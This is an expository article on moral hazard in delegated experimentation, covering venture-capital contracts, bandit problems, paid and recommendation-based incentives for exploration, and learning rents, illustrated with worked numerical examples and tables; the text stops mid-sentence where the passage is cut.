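# Moral hazard in delegated experimentation: why agents experiment too little and which incentives correct it

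## The problem of paying someone to experiment

In delegated experimentation, a principal pays an agent to try something that may not work. Moral hazard arises when effort is burdensome for the agent and the principal cannot observe it, only whether he has succeeded. Both learn from failure, because the longer the agent actually works without success, the less likely it is that the idea can work at all. Economists have studied these contracts since the late 1990s and commonly find that the parties run too few trials, stopping when another would still be worthwhile.

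*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) begins with a pharmaceutical firm that hires a scientist to develop a drug. Neither knows yet whether the drug is viable. The firm cannot tell how hard the scientist works, but it can observe a success, such as a trial in which the drug proves effective, and write it into a contract. An investor who funds a start-up is in much the same position. In the model in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997), a founder with no wealth of his own receives money each period and can spend it on the venture or on himself, and the investor cannot tell which.

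*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) applies the same structure to contract farming, where a company supplies new seeds to a farmer and agrees to buy the crop before anyone knows whether the seeds will do well on that farm. Another of its examples is a publisher paying an advance for a book that may turn out to be impossible to write in the time allowed. An earlier presentation with the same title (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2013) used the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10 per cent more accurate, a target that might have been out of reach.

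The outcomes of such projects are hard to predict. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent ended at a loss for the investors. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the money, and these produced about half of the gross return. At one large and successful venture capital firm, the scores that partners gave each company at the time of the first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual return. That figure covers only companies the firm chose to fund, so the partners may well have been good at rejecting hopeless cases. Among the companies they funded, though, they could hardly tell which would succeed without paying to find out.

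Hidden effort is harder to document. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) studies 580 agreements in which a financing firm, typically a large drug company, paid a biotechnology firm to do research. Executives interviewed for the paper said that researchers' use of the money for other projects was a major worry. In 1993, for instance, Alkermes sued its partner Cortex Pharmaceuticals, alleging that Cortex's work on a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels violated Alkermes's exclusive rights. The research firms in the sample commonly ran several alliances at once, so they had the opportunity to divert money, but this doesn't show how much they diverted. *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) cites plainer cases of shirking, in which contract research organisations created fake patient profiles in clinical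 trials.

### A project that can succeed only once

Bergemann and Hege model a project that is either good or bad. A good project succeeds with probability *p* in each period of full work, and a bad project never succeeds. The first success yields a fixed prize *R* and ends the project, which makes it a one-success project. A trial is one period of full work and costs *cp*, where *c* is the cost per unit of success probability. The agent can also work more slowly, which lowers the cost and the chance of success proportionally.

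Suppose the project is good with probability 0.5, and let *p* = 0.2, *c* = 2 and *R* = 20. A trial then costs 0.4, a good project succeeds in one trial out of five on average, and success is worth 20. There is no discounting, so a gain counts the same whenever it comes.

Consider 100 such projects, 50 good and 50 bad, and run one trial on each. Ten of the good ones succeed. Ninety projects remain, of which 40 are good, so the probability that a project which has just failed once is good is 40/90, or 0.444. That probability is the belief. In general, if the belief before a trial is *a*, Bayes' rule gives the belief after a failure as

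*a′* = *a*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *ap*).

The numerator is the probability that the project is good and fails anyway. The denominator is the probability of a failure from any cause. The rule becomes simpler in terms of odds, the probability of a good project divided by the probability of a bad one:

*a′*/(1 − *a′*) = (1 − *p*) × *a*/(1 − *a*).

Each failed trial in the example therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8. The odds start at 1 and are 0.8 to the power *n* after *n* failures. The belief falls fastest when it is near one half and more slowly as it approaches zero, because another failure is then less surprising. The first failure lowers the belief by 0.056 and the tenth by 0.021.

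When should the work stop? Imagine a planner who bears all the costs and receives all the gains. A trial at belief *a* yields the prize with probability *ap*, so it pays for itself as long as *apR* is at least *cp*. The success probability cancels, which leaves the efficient stopping belief

*a\** = *c*/*R*.

In the example this is 2/20, or 0.1. The planner only needs to consider the current trial, because success ends the project and failure can only lower the belief, so a trial that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later. The calculation changes in bandit problems where a success makes further gains possible. As long as the belief is above *a\**, the planner works at full speed.

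A belief of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. After nine failures the odds are 0.134, still above 0.111, so a tenth trial is worthwhile. After ten failures they are 0.107, and the planner stops.

| Trial | Belief before the trial | Expected net gain from the trial | Total value of a plan that stops after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.600 | 1.600 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 1.378 | 2.840 |
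| 3 | 0.390 | 1.161 | 3.792 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.954 | 4.514 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.762 | 5.051 |
| 6 | 0.247 | 0.587 | 5.441 |
| 7 | 0.208 | 0.431 | 5.713 |
| 8 | 0.173 | 0.293 | 5.890 |
| 9 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 5.992 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.073 | 6.034 |
| 11 | 0.097 | −0.012 | 6.027 |

The last column gives values at the start, before anyone knows how many trials the project will need. It follows from a formula of Bergemann and Hege, which without discounting has two parts. On a good project a trial costs 0.4 and succeeds one time in five, so the average outlay per success is 2 and the net gain from a success is 18. The project is good half the time, which makes 9, and a good project succeeds within ten trials with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.893. A bad project uses up all ten trials at a cost of 4, again half the time. The value of the project is therefore

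9(1 − 0.8^10) − 0.2 × 10 = 6.03.

Efficient experimentation still abandons some good projects. About 11 per cent of good projects never succeed in ten trials, and a planner who knew this in advance would still stop at that point. Under-experimentation means running fewer trials, or running them more slowly, than is efficient, so an abandoned project that later succeeds for someone else is not proof that it occurred. The loss depends on how early the agent stops. Stopping one trial early lowers expected value by 0.04, while stopping after five trials lowers it by 0.98, about a sixth of the project's value.

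### What the principal cannot see

The planner's role is now split between two people, a principal and an agent. The principal supplies 0.4 for each trial and owns the prize, and the agent either spends the money on the project or keeps it. Bergemann and Hege regard this as equivalent to the more traditional model, where the agent must exert effort and may prefer to rest.

Economists call this a problem of hidden action. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) sets out the standard version, which goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1979 work. The principal offers a contract that ties pay to output. The agent either signs or takes his outside option, which is whatever he could earn elsewhere. If he signs, he chooses an action that the principal does not see, and output depends on that action and on chance. A workable contract must satisfy two constraints. The agent must do at least as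 well with the action the principal wants as with any other, and at least as well by signing as by walking away.

In Holmström's version the agent dislikes risk, so motivating him with pay that varies with output is expensive. Most models of experimentation instead assume that both parties care only about expected amounts. The difficulty then often comes from limited liability, the rule that the agent can never be made to pay the principal, as when the agent is a founder without savings.

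Suppose the contract covers a single trial at belief 0.5 and the agent's outside option is worth nothing. He can pocket 0.4 for certain by not working. If he works, he succeeds with probability 0.1, so the principal must promise him a bonus of at least 4 for success. With a bonus of 4, he expects to earn 0.4 while spending nothing of his own. This 0.4 is his rent, the surplus over his cost and his outside option. If he had money, the principal could recover the rent by charging him 0.4 to sign, but limited liability rules this out.

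A rich agent could go further and buy the entire project for up to 6.03. He would then bear every cost and collect the prize, so it would be in his interest to run all ten trials. Li finds in a related model that the principal can reach the efficient outcome, and keep all the gains from it, if either hidden effort or limited liability is absent.

Commitment is the principal's ability to bind herself in advance to later payments and a stopping date. It matters most near the end. At the tenth trial the expected prize is 0.47 and the cost is 0.4, which leaves 0.07 for the two parties to share. A principal who must also give the agent a reason to work will want to stop before then, unless she has already committed to continue. She may also announce a deadline to make the agent work before it, and then be tempted to extend it.

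All of these difficulties arise because failure is ambiguous. When a period passes without a success, the project may be bad, it may be good but unlucky, or the agent may have done nothing, and the result looks the same in each case. Failure is also weak evidence of idleness. At the start of the example, an honest trial fails 90 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the agent does nothing. Even an agent who works throughout has a 55 per cent chance of ten failures in a row. If the principal initially thought the agent equally likely to work every time or not at all, then after those ten failures the principal would still see a 36 per cent chance that the agent had worked every time. Punishing failure as though it proved shirking would therefore often punish honest agents.

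The agent, by contrast, knows whether he worked. Suppose the principal expects work and the agent secretly skips the first trial. She sees no success and lowers her belief that the project is good from 0.5 to 0.444, while his stays at 0.5 because he has learned nothing. A bonus for a later success is then worth more to him than she thinks. Bergemann and Hege use the term "learning rent" for the extra pay the principal must offer because the agent could do this. It does not arise in a hidden-action problem where everyone knows from the start how likely work is to succeed.

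### From slot machines to contracts

The mathematics of experimentation is older than its use in contracts. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) describes a multi-armed bandit as a set of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player wants to use the best machine but can learn about a machine only by playing it. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's summary of this conflict as "information versus immediate payoff".

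Bergemann and Välimäki (2008), in *Bandit Problems*, list a 1952 article by the statistician Herbert Robbins on the sequential design of experiments among the early works. Michael Rothschild brought the problem into economics in 1974. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, he showed that a monopolist who does not know the demand for his product often faces a problem like a two-armed bandit, with prices as the arms. Later work, notably by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris in 1999 and by Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps in 2005, added several players who learn from one another. Halac and colleagues build their contracting model on the 2005 version. Working on the project corresponds to pulling a risky arm, which requires the agent's effort, and shirking corresponds to pulling a safe one.

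A gambler in the original problem pays for his own pulls and keeps his own winnings, so nobody needs to persuade him to play. Research on venture finance in the 1990s, by contrast, dealt at length with conflicts between founders and investors, but Bergemann and Hege found that it contained little on how financing and learning interact over time. Their 1998 model combined the two, and Halac and colleagues and Khalil and colleagues both trace the literature on contracting for experimentation to it. Khalil and colleagues observe that most later papers treat either moral hazard or adverse selection alone. Adverse selection arises when the agent knows something relevant before he signs, such as his own ability.

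## Why short-sighted agents explore too little

A short-sighted agent weighs only the immediate payoff of an action and ignores what it might teach him for later. In a one-success project, he still stops at exactly the right point, although ignoring the value of information might be expected to make him stop too soon.

In the running example, a success ends the project, so what it reveals about the project is of no further use. The planner therefore needs to consider only the current trial, as a short-sighted owner does. Both give up once the belief falls below *c*/*R*, or 0.1, which takes ten failures. Bergemann and Hege's model includes a discount factor, but it does not appear in their stopping rule. A very impatient owner would value the project less but abandon it at the same belief.

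### When a discovery goes on paying

The result changes if the owner can use a success again. Suppose a success in the running example also shows him how to make a second product, worth a further 20 after costs. A far-sighted owner values a success at 40 and stops when his belief falls to 2/40, or 0.05, which happens after 14 failures. A short-sighted owner counts only the first 20 and stops after ten failures. Stopping early reduces the project's value of 15.36 by 0.40. This loss is small, but it grows with the number of later uses he ignores.

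*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003), a working paper that became Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), is mainly about several people who watch one another's experiments, but it first solves the case of a single decision-maker for whom a discovery pays for ever. He can use a safe arm, which yields a steady income *s*, or a risky arm, which may be good or bad. A bad risky arm yields nothing. A good one yields lump sums at random moments, at an average rate of λ per year, and these average *g* per year in total, which is more than *s*. The first lump sum proves that the arm is good, and he uses it permanently from then on.

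A short-sighted decision-maker with belief *a* expects *ga* from the risky arm and *s* from the safe one. He therefore gives up on the risky arm when his belief falls to

*a* = *s*/*g*.

A patient decision-maker accepts a lower income for a while because he may discover something. If *r* is his discount rate, his cutoff is the belief at which

*s* − *ga* = λ*a*(*g* − *s*)/*r*.

The left side is the income he gives up by using the risky arm. The right side is the chance of a discovery, λ*a* per year, multiplied by the value of earning *g* instead of *s* for ever. Writing *m* for *r*/λ and solving for the belief gives the formula of Cripps and colleagues:

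*a* = *ms* / ((*m* + 1)(*g* − *s*) + *ms*).

Let *s* = 1, *g* = 4 and *m* = 0.5. The short-sighted cutoff is 0.25 and the patient cutoff is 0.5/5, or 0.10. At a belief of 0.10, the risky arm yields an average of only 0.4 a year, which is 0.6 less than the safe arm. The prospect of a discovery is worth 0.1 × 3/0.5, or 0.6, which offsets this shortfall.

These values correspond to a good arm that takes five years on average to produce its first success (λ = 0.2) and a decision-maker who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year (*r* = 0.1). If both decision-makers start with a belief of 0.5 that the arm is good, the short-sighted one gives up after 5.5 years without a success and the patient one after 11 years. The short-sighted one therefore abandons a third of good arms, compared with a ninth for the patient one. If the belief starts at 0.2, the short-sighted decision-maker never tries the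 risky arm, so he never learns whether it is good.

### Impatience, short tenure and succession

Economists and computer scientists describe agents as myopic for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

An impatient agent discounts later gains more heavily than the principal does. If he discounts at 40 per cent a year instead of 10, *m* rises from 0.5 to 2 and his cutoff rises from 0.10 to 0.18. He experiments too little only when he is less patient than the principal. If everyone concerned discounts at 40 per cent, 0.18 is the efficient cutoff. Deferred pay is an expensive way to correct the problem, because a bonus of 10 due in five years costs the principal 6.1 in present value but is worth only 1.4 to the agent.

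An agent with a short tenure may be as patient as the principal and still expect to be gone before a discovery pays off. Suppose he could leave at any moment and stays a little over three years on average. This has the same effect on his choices as adding 30 percentage points to his discount rate, so his cutoff is also 0.18. Deferred pay works much better for him if he keeps his claim after leaving, because he values the bonus of 10 at 6.1, as the principal does. Pay tied entirely to current results has a stronger effect than a short tenure, since it gives even a patient, permanent employee the cutoff of 0.25. The economist Gustavo Manso's contract for innovation, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success, is meant for situations like this.

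The remaining cause is a succession of agents who each act once. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) gives examples such as choosing a film, a hotel or a doctor. Each person's experience may help those who choose later, but he has little reason to consider their interests. Even if he is patient and faces no risk of dismissal, he compares only *ga* with *s* because he won't choose again.

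| Who chooses | *m* | Cutoff belief | Years without success before giving up | Good arms abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient owner | 0.5 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 11% |
| Impatient agent, discounting at 40 per cent | 2 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 22% |
| Patient agent with a tenure of just over three years | 2 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 22% |
| Agent paid only for current results | – | 0.25 | 5.5 | 33% |
| Succession of agents who each choose once | – | 0.25 | 5.5 | 33% |

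All rows start from a belief of 0.5. The years for the succession assume that each agent sees what happened to those before him.

### When impatience helps the principal

These calculations concern an agent's choice between two methods. If the principal instead worries that the agent will keep the money, an impatient agent can be easier to motivate.

In a two-trial contract in the running example, the belief after one failure is 0.444, and the principal must promise a bonus of 4.5 at the second trial to make working as attractive as keeping the 0.4. At the first trial, an agent who ignores the future needs a bonus of 4, as in a one-trial contract. A patient agent needs 4.9. He could keep the 0.4 today and try for the 4.5 tomorrow with his belief still at 0.5, so the principal has to pay him extra not to postpone the work. An agent who values a payoff tomorrow at half what it would be worth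 today needs 4.45.

Bergemann and Hege find this effect in contracts of any length. A more myopic entrepreneur is less tempted to divert funds now and rely on a later success. But even a wholly short-sighted agent keeps the rent of 0.4 from a single trial, so impatience doesn't remove the problem of hidden effort. Impatient parties also don't necessarily run more trials. Investor and entrepreneur share one discount factor in this model, so lowering it also lowers the present value of the later successes that must cover the cost of the contract.

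### Paying successive agents to explore

An online shop wants reviews of a new camera, but each customer would rather buy the camera with the best reviews so far, so the shop can offer a discount on the new one. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015) use this example in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* to explain a model that Peter Frazier, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg introduced in 2014. They also suggest that research funding works similarly, with grants drawing scientists towards questions that offer little in the short run.

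In the model, agents arrive one at a time and know everything that earlier agents found. Each chooses the option with the highest sum of expected payoff and attached payment. To steer an agent towards an option, the principal must therefore pay the difference between the best expected payoff and that option's expected payoff. With the two arms above, she pays nothing for the risky arm while the belief is above 0.25. At a belief of 0.15, the risky arm is worth 0.6 and the safe arm 1, so she pays 0.4. At a belief of 0.10, she pays 0.6.

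Kempe (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, describes what the principal can achieve with a given budget. Suppose that she could earn a total of OPT by making every choice herself. Let *b* be the amount she spends on payments and *ρ* the reward she can be sure of, both as fractions of OPT, and let *γ* be the discount factor for one round. She can guarantee *ρ* with a budget of *b*, whatever the options are like, if and only if

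√*b* + √(1 − *ρ*) ≥ √*γ*.

For *γ* = 0.9 the condition gives the following values.

| Payments as a share of OPT | Reward she can guarantee as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 |

The first payments raise the guaranteed reward by far the most. Spending 5 per cent of OPT raises it from 10 to 47 per cent, while going from 90 to 100 per cent costs a further 50 per cent of OPT. These guarantees hold even for the least favourable set of options, so in an ordinary case the principal may earn much more for the same money.

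Under the policy behind the result, the principal lets the agent choose for himself with some fixed probability in each round, and otherwise pays him to take the option that a far-sighted planner would choose. The planner's strategy advances in only some rounds, so its rewards arrive later. The proof uses a bound on how much reward a planner loses by acting as though she were less patient.

People also differ in how they respond to money. A professional photographer may refuse to compromise on quality for a discount that would satisfy an amateur. If the principal knows how much each agent values money, she can still offer him exactly enough to change his mind. If she knows only how these values vary across the population, some of her offers will be too low and others higher than necessary. Han and colleagues show that her guarantee can only improve as her information about each agent becomes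 more precise.

A principal can pay agents for exploring only if she can see which option they chose. A funding agency may be unable to tell whether a scientist reached a result by following an ambitious plan or by stumbling on it during routine work, in which case it can pay only for results. Han and colleagues prove that a principal facing this hidden-action problem cannot in general get agents to choose the best options. A reward for a good result also makes the familiar option more attractive if that option sometimes produces the same result.

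### Recommendations instead of payments

A principal who knows more than the agents may not need to pay them to explore. In *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) consider a planner who sees every earlier outcome and decides what to tell each new agent. Hörner and Skrzypacz illustrate the idea with a navigation app and two roads into a city.

Suppose the parkway's payoff today is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, and the interstate's anywhere between −5 and 5. The average is 2 for the parkway and 0 for the interstate. One trip reveals a road's payoff for the whole day, and each driver travels only once. The first driver takes the parkway because it has the higher average.

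If the app publishes the first driver's result, the second driver tries the interstate only when the parkway's payoff was below 0, which happens one time in six. Suppose instead that the app shows the second driver only whether the payoff was below 1. When it was, he knows that the payoff lies between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. The interstate also averages 0, so he is willing to try it. This happens one time in three, so withholding the exact figure doubles the chance that the second driver explores.

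When the parkway's true payoff lies between 0 and 1, the second driver gives up 0.5 on average by taking the interstate. Each later driver can then take the better road and gains about 1.02 on average compared with staying on the parkway, so a single later driver is enough to make the experiment worthwhile. Before he hears the app's message, the second driver expects to do at least as well by using the app as by ignoring it, because the message sometimes helps him avoid a bad parkway.

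Kremer and colleagues find that the best policy for two options of this kind divides the possible results of the first trip into ranges. The range the result falls in determines which later driver explores. Drivers further back will explore even after a fairly good first trip, because a recommendation to take the interstate may mean that an earlier driver found it better.

Recommendations cannot always get agents to explore. If the parkway's payoff lies between 1 and 3, even its worst result beats the interstate's average of 0. Nothing the app could truthfully tell the second driver about the parkway would persuade him to try the interstate, though a large enough payment would.

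One trip is enough to learn about a road, but many products need more than one trial. Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study a recommender whose goal is for consumers to learn about a new product together. In the version that Hörner and Skrzypacz present, a good product is worth 1 to a consumer and a bad one 0. Enthusiasts try it regardless. Other consumers have an alternative worth *k*, which is more than their initial belief *a*₀ that the product is good, so at first they don't try it. Occasionally someone who tries a good product reports that it is good, but nobody reports this about a bad one.

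Once a report arrives, the recommender suggests the product to everyone. Before that, it may also suggest the product to some of the reluctant consumers, a practice that Che and Hörner call "spamming". A consumer who receives the suggestion can't tell whether it follows a real report. If the belief without a report has fallen to *a*, the largest share of reluctant consumers who can receive the suggestion and still want to follow it is

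(1 − *k*)(*a*₀ − *a*) / ((1 − *a*₀)(*k* − *a*)).

Let *a*₀ = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5. At launch the share is zero, because everyone knows that no report can have arrived yet. When the belief has fallen to 0.35, the share is 28 per cent. At a belief of 0.30, there is a one in seven chance that a report has come in, and the share rises to 42 per cent. The recommender therefore explores least at the start, when exploration would be most informative, and stops spamming once its belief about the product is low enough.

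The scheme works only if consumers cannot compare their messages or learn about the product elsewhere, and if the recommender sticks to the policy it announced. Competition is another problem. Hörner and Skrzypacz discuss work by the economist He in which rival platforms attract early users by recommending whatever is best for those users now, which leaves less information for later users.

Keeping every recommendation attractive to the person who receives it can also slow learning a great deal. Computer scientists measure this by regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. According to *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, the early general algorithms had regret larger by an exponential factor than that of algorithms free to ignore incentives. Sellke and Slivkins greatly reduced the problem in 2022 by proving that agents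 will willingly follow Thompson sampling after a moderate number of initial trials of each option, which someone still has to arrange. Thompson sampling is a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one.

### When the principal must learn what to pay

The payment rule for successive agents requires the principal to know how the agent ranks his options. A shop offering a coupon usually doesn't know this, and the customer may not know his own preferences well either. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, study a principal who faces such an agent over *T* rounds with *K* options.

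In each round, the principal attaches a payment to each option. The agent estimates each option's value to him based on his average reward from it so far, then picks the option with the highest sum of estimate and payment. The agent and the principal each receive a separate reward from that choice. The principal can see his choice and her own reward, but not his reward or his estimates.

This short-sighted agent can permanently abandon a good option after one bad early result. Suppose an option is really worth 0.9 to him but gave him only 0.1 the first time, and he values another at 0.5. Without a payment, he won't go back to the better option. A payment slightly above 0.4 brings him back, and the principal can lower it as his estimate recovers. She is trying to find the smallest sufficient payment while her own experiments keep changing it. Liu and Ratliff's algorithm therefore sends the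 agent back to poor options from time to time, which makes later searches for the right payment easier.

Regret in this game is the principal's total shortfall compared with someone who knows the best payment in every round. Liu and Ratliff prove a bound of order √(*KT* log(*KT*)), which is close to the lowest possible. If the agent also experiments unpredictably, but less often over time, their bound is of order *T*^(2/3) for a fixed number of options. An earlier algorithm had a bound of about *T*^(11/12), even though it required the agent to know the true average values of his options. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on the average shortfall per round over a million rounds are about 0.001 for √*T*, 0.01 for *T*^(2/3) and 0.32 for *T*^(11/12), so the older guarantee would still be of little practical use.

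In Liu and Ratliff's model the principal can pay for the agent's choice itself, whereas *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets her pay only for outcomes, which depend partly on chance. Its regret bound grows as *T*^(2/3) when she doesn't know the agent's costs and as √*T* when she does. Not knowing his costs therefore slows her learning considerably. Wu and colleagues also allow for a far-sighted agent who accepts a loss now to reach a position where the contract pays him more. They expect a short-sighted agent to be easier to handle, much as Bergemann and Hege found for an entrepreneur tempted to postpone his work.

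Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, apply a contract of this kind to work done with language models. The agent secretly chooses between a cheap model and a more capable one, and decides how many tokens (units of text) to use. The principal sees only the quality of the answer and pays him a fixed share of its value. If the share is small, he uses the cheap model, and in some cases he switches to the capable one once the share passes a threshold. With a single model, the best share for the principal is √*τ*, where *τ* is the smallest share at which the agent would do any work. If *τ* = 0.04, she offers 20 per cent and receives 80 per cent of the quality the model could reach with unlimited tokens. An agent who kept the full value would deliver 96 per cent. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their contract model to six pairs of open-weight language models on mathematics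 and general-knowledge questions. When principal and agent both used bandit algorithms to learn, they ended up close to the predicted contract and choices.

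## How hidden effort makes each trial more expensive

When a principal cannot see whether the agent works, each trial costs her more than the 0.4 needed to run it, and the extra cost rises with the number of trials she promises. Bergemann and Hege calculate the rate of this increase in their model of an investor and an entrepreneur who can pocket the money meant for each trial.

Only a success proves that the agent used any of the money properly. The cheapest contract therefore pays him nothing until the project succeeds, and then gives him a share *S* of the prize *R*. If he works on a single trial at belief *a*, he receives *SR* with probability *ap*. If he doesn't, he keeps *cp*. He works as long as

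*apSR* ≥ *cp*, or equivalently *SR* ≥ *c*/*a*.

At a belief of 0.5, the reward must be at least 4, as in the one-trial contract described earlier. The necessary reward rises as the belief falls. By the ninth trial the belief is 0.144, and the agent would need 13.9 out of a prize of 20 even if this were his only trial.

### Two trials, worked by hand

With two trials, the belief after a first failure is 0.444, so the reward for success on the second trial must be 4.5. An agent who worked on the first trial and failed then succeeds on the second with probability 0.089, so the second trial is worth 0.4 to him.

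Now suppose he skips the first trial and keeps the 0.4. As in the earlier example of a skipped trial, the investor's belief falls to 0.444 while his stays at 0.5. She pays for the second trial as planned. He believes it will succeed with probability 0.1, so the reward of 4.5 is worth 0.45 to him. Skipping the first trial therefore brings him 0.85 in total.

If he works on the first trial, he wins its reward *w* with probability 0.1. With probability 0.9 he fails and goes on to a second trial worth 0.4. He is willing to work if

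0.1*w* + 0.9 × 0.4 ≥ 0.85,

which gives *w* = 4.9. His rent from the whole contract is then 0.85.

Skipping the first trial appeals to the agent partly because he keeps the money. It also keeps the project alive, whereas honest work has a one in ten chance of ending it, along with his payments. Skipping also leaves him more optimistic than the investor, and this gap produces the learning rent. If she could see that the belief was still 0.5, she would offer only 4 for the second trial, and skipping the first would bring him 0.8 instead of 0.85. The learning rent is the difference of 0.05.

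With rewards of 4.9 and 4.5, the agent works both times, so the two beliefs never diverge. The investor still pays the learning rent, because it keeps the agent from deceiving the investor.

### Why the rent accelerates

In a longer contract the agent could skip many combinations of trials, but it is enough to deter him from skipping one and working on all the rest. After skipping a trial, he is more optimistic than the contract was designed for, so the later rewards are more than enough to make him work.

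The investor pays for every trial, so an agent who works gains only from the rewards, and these come only if the project is good. The value he places on the rest of the contract is therefore proportional to his belief. If an honest agent's belief falls from *a* to *a′* after a failure, an agent who skipped that trial values what remains at *a*/*a′* times as much. Without discounting, this gives

rent now = *cp* + (*a*/*a′*) × rent from the next trial onwards.

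In the running example, the first trial adds 0.40 to the rent, the second 0.45, the fifth 0.69 and the tenth 1.69. For *T* trials the total is

0.2*T* + 0.8(1.25^*T* − 1).

The 1.25 is 1/(1 − *p*). The surplus, meaning the expected value of the prize minus the cost of the trials, is 9(1 − 0.8^*T*) − 0.2*T*, as before. With more trials, the surplus levels off while the rent grows faster and faster.

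| Trials promised | Surplus | Agent's rent | Learning rent included in it | Left for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 1.36 | 0.16 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 4.51 | 1.95 | 0.35 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5.05 | 2.64 | 0.64 | 2.41 |
| 6 | 5.44 | 3.45 | 1.05 | 1.99 |
| 7 | 5.71 | 4.41 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 5.89 | 5.57 | 2.37 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 5.99 | 6.96 | 3.36 | −0.97 |
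| 10 | 6.03 | 8.65 | 4.65 | −2.62 |

The learning rent is negligible in a short contract but makes up more than half of the rent in a ten-trial contract. Without it, the rent for ten trials would be 4.00, less than the surplus of 6.03. An investor who could track the agent's true belief and still commit to stopping after ten trials could therefore fund the efficient number of trials.

### The agent's share of the prize

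Bergemann and Hege also derive the smallest share that keeps the agent working at each date *t*. With *δ* for the discount factor and *q* for *δ*/(1 − *p*), it is

*S* = *c*(1 − *p*)/(*aR*) + (*cp*/*R*) × (1 − *δ*^(*T* − *t*))/(1 − *δ*) + (*cp*(1 − *a*)/(*aR*)) × (1 − *q*^(*T* − *t*))/(1 − *q*).

Here *T* − *t* is the number of trials left, including the current one, and *a* is the belief at date *t*. Without discounting, the fraction in the middle term equals *T* − *t*.

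The formula combines three costs of hidden action. The static cost is the share *c*/(*aR*) that a single trial would require. The intertemporal cost arises because the agent can put off the work and still be paid to do it later. It depends on the number of trials left, not on the belief. The informational cost, the source of the learning rent, arises because the agent's belief stays high when he puts off the work. The static cost is multiplied by 1 − *p* because the other two terms also cover part of the present trial.

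For a four-trial contract in the running example, the rewards divide as follows, with all of the present trial counted as static.

| Trial | Static | Intertemporal | Informational | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.20 | 1.91 | 7.11 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 6.71 |
| 3 | 5.13 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 6.31 |
| 4 | 5.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.91 |

The static part rises as the project looks worse, but the informational part falls by the same amount. The reward still drops by exactly 0.4 from one trial to the next because it includes an extra 0.4 for each remaining trial. This extra compensates the agent for the payments he could have pocketed if a success had not ended them. Li finds that, without discounting, the reward can stay constant when the agent supplies only effort and has no funds to divert, in the case where the principal sees any promising finding as soon as the agent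 does.

Discounting can make the reward rise instead, as it does for the impatient agent described earlier, who needs 4.45 for the first of two trials and 4.5 for the second. Bergemann and Hege prove that the entrepreneur's share can rise at first and then fall, but never the reverse, and that it falls throughout if discounting is weak enough. In their example of 50 monthly trials, with a starting belief of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99, the share starts at about 66 per cent and ends at 47 per cent. A single trial with the same starting belief would require only 21 per cent.

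They compare the agent's position to holding an option. The right to postpone work is worth more when he has longer to use it and when each trial would reveal more. They also see a parallel in venture capital, where founders' stakes shrink from one financing round to the next. This is weak support for the model, because a founder's stake also shrinks whenever the company issues shares to investors.

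### Eight trials, four or seven

Ten trials are efficient in the running example, but the number the agent gets depends on who captures the surplus and whether the parties can sign a long-term contract.

Bergemann and Hege assume that investors compete. The entrepreneur proposes a contract, and an investor accepts if she expects at least to break even over its whole length. The entrepreneur keeps any surplus beyond that. Investors can therefore fund trials as long as the surplus covers the rent, which it does for eight trials but not for nine. The 0.32 left over after eight could fund a ninth trial at about a quarter of full scale. A full ten-trial contract would have to pay the entrepreneur 20.5 for success on the first trial, which is more than the prize.

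If the investor pays only the minimum rewards, she expects a profit on each of the first five trials and a loss on each of the last three. On the eighth, the agent's reward is 11.54, which leaves her 8.46 if the trial succeeds. Her expected return is therefore 0.29 on an outlay of 0.40. After five failures she would rather withdraw, so the contract works only if she has committed to all eight trials at the start. The agent must also be committed, because if he could move to a cheaper investor during the profitable trials, the first investor would never earn enough to cover the later losses. Bergemann and Hege connect this with William Sahlman's observation that venture capitalists often hold rights protecting them against such competition.

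A principal who keeps the profit herself stops much sooner. The fourth trial adds 0.72 to the surplus and 0.59 to the rent, so she includes it. The fifth adds 0.54 to the surplus and 0.69 to the rent, so she doesn't. After *n* failures, she wants another trial only if

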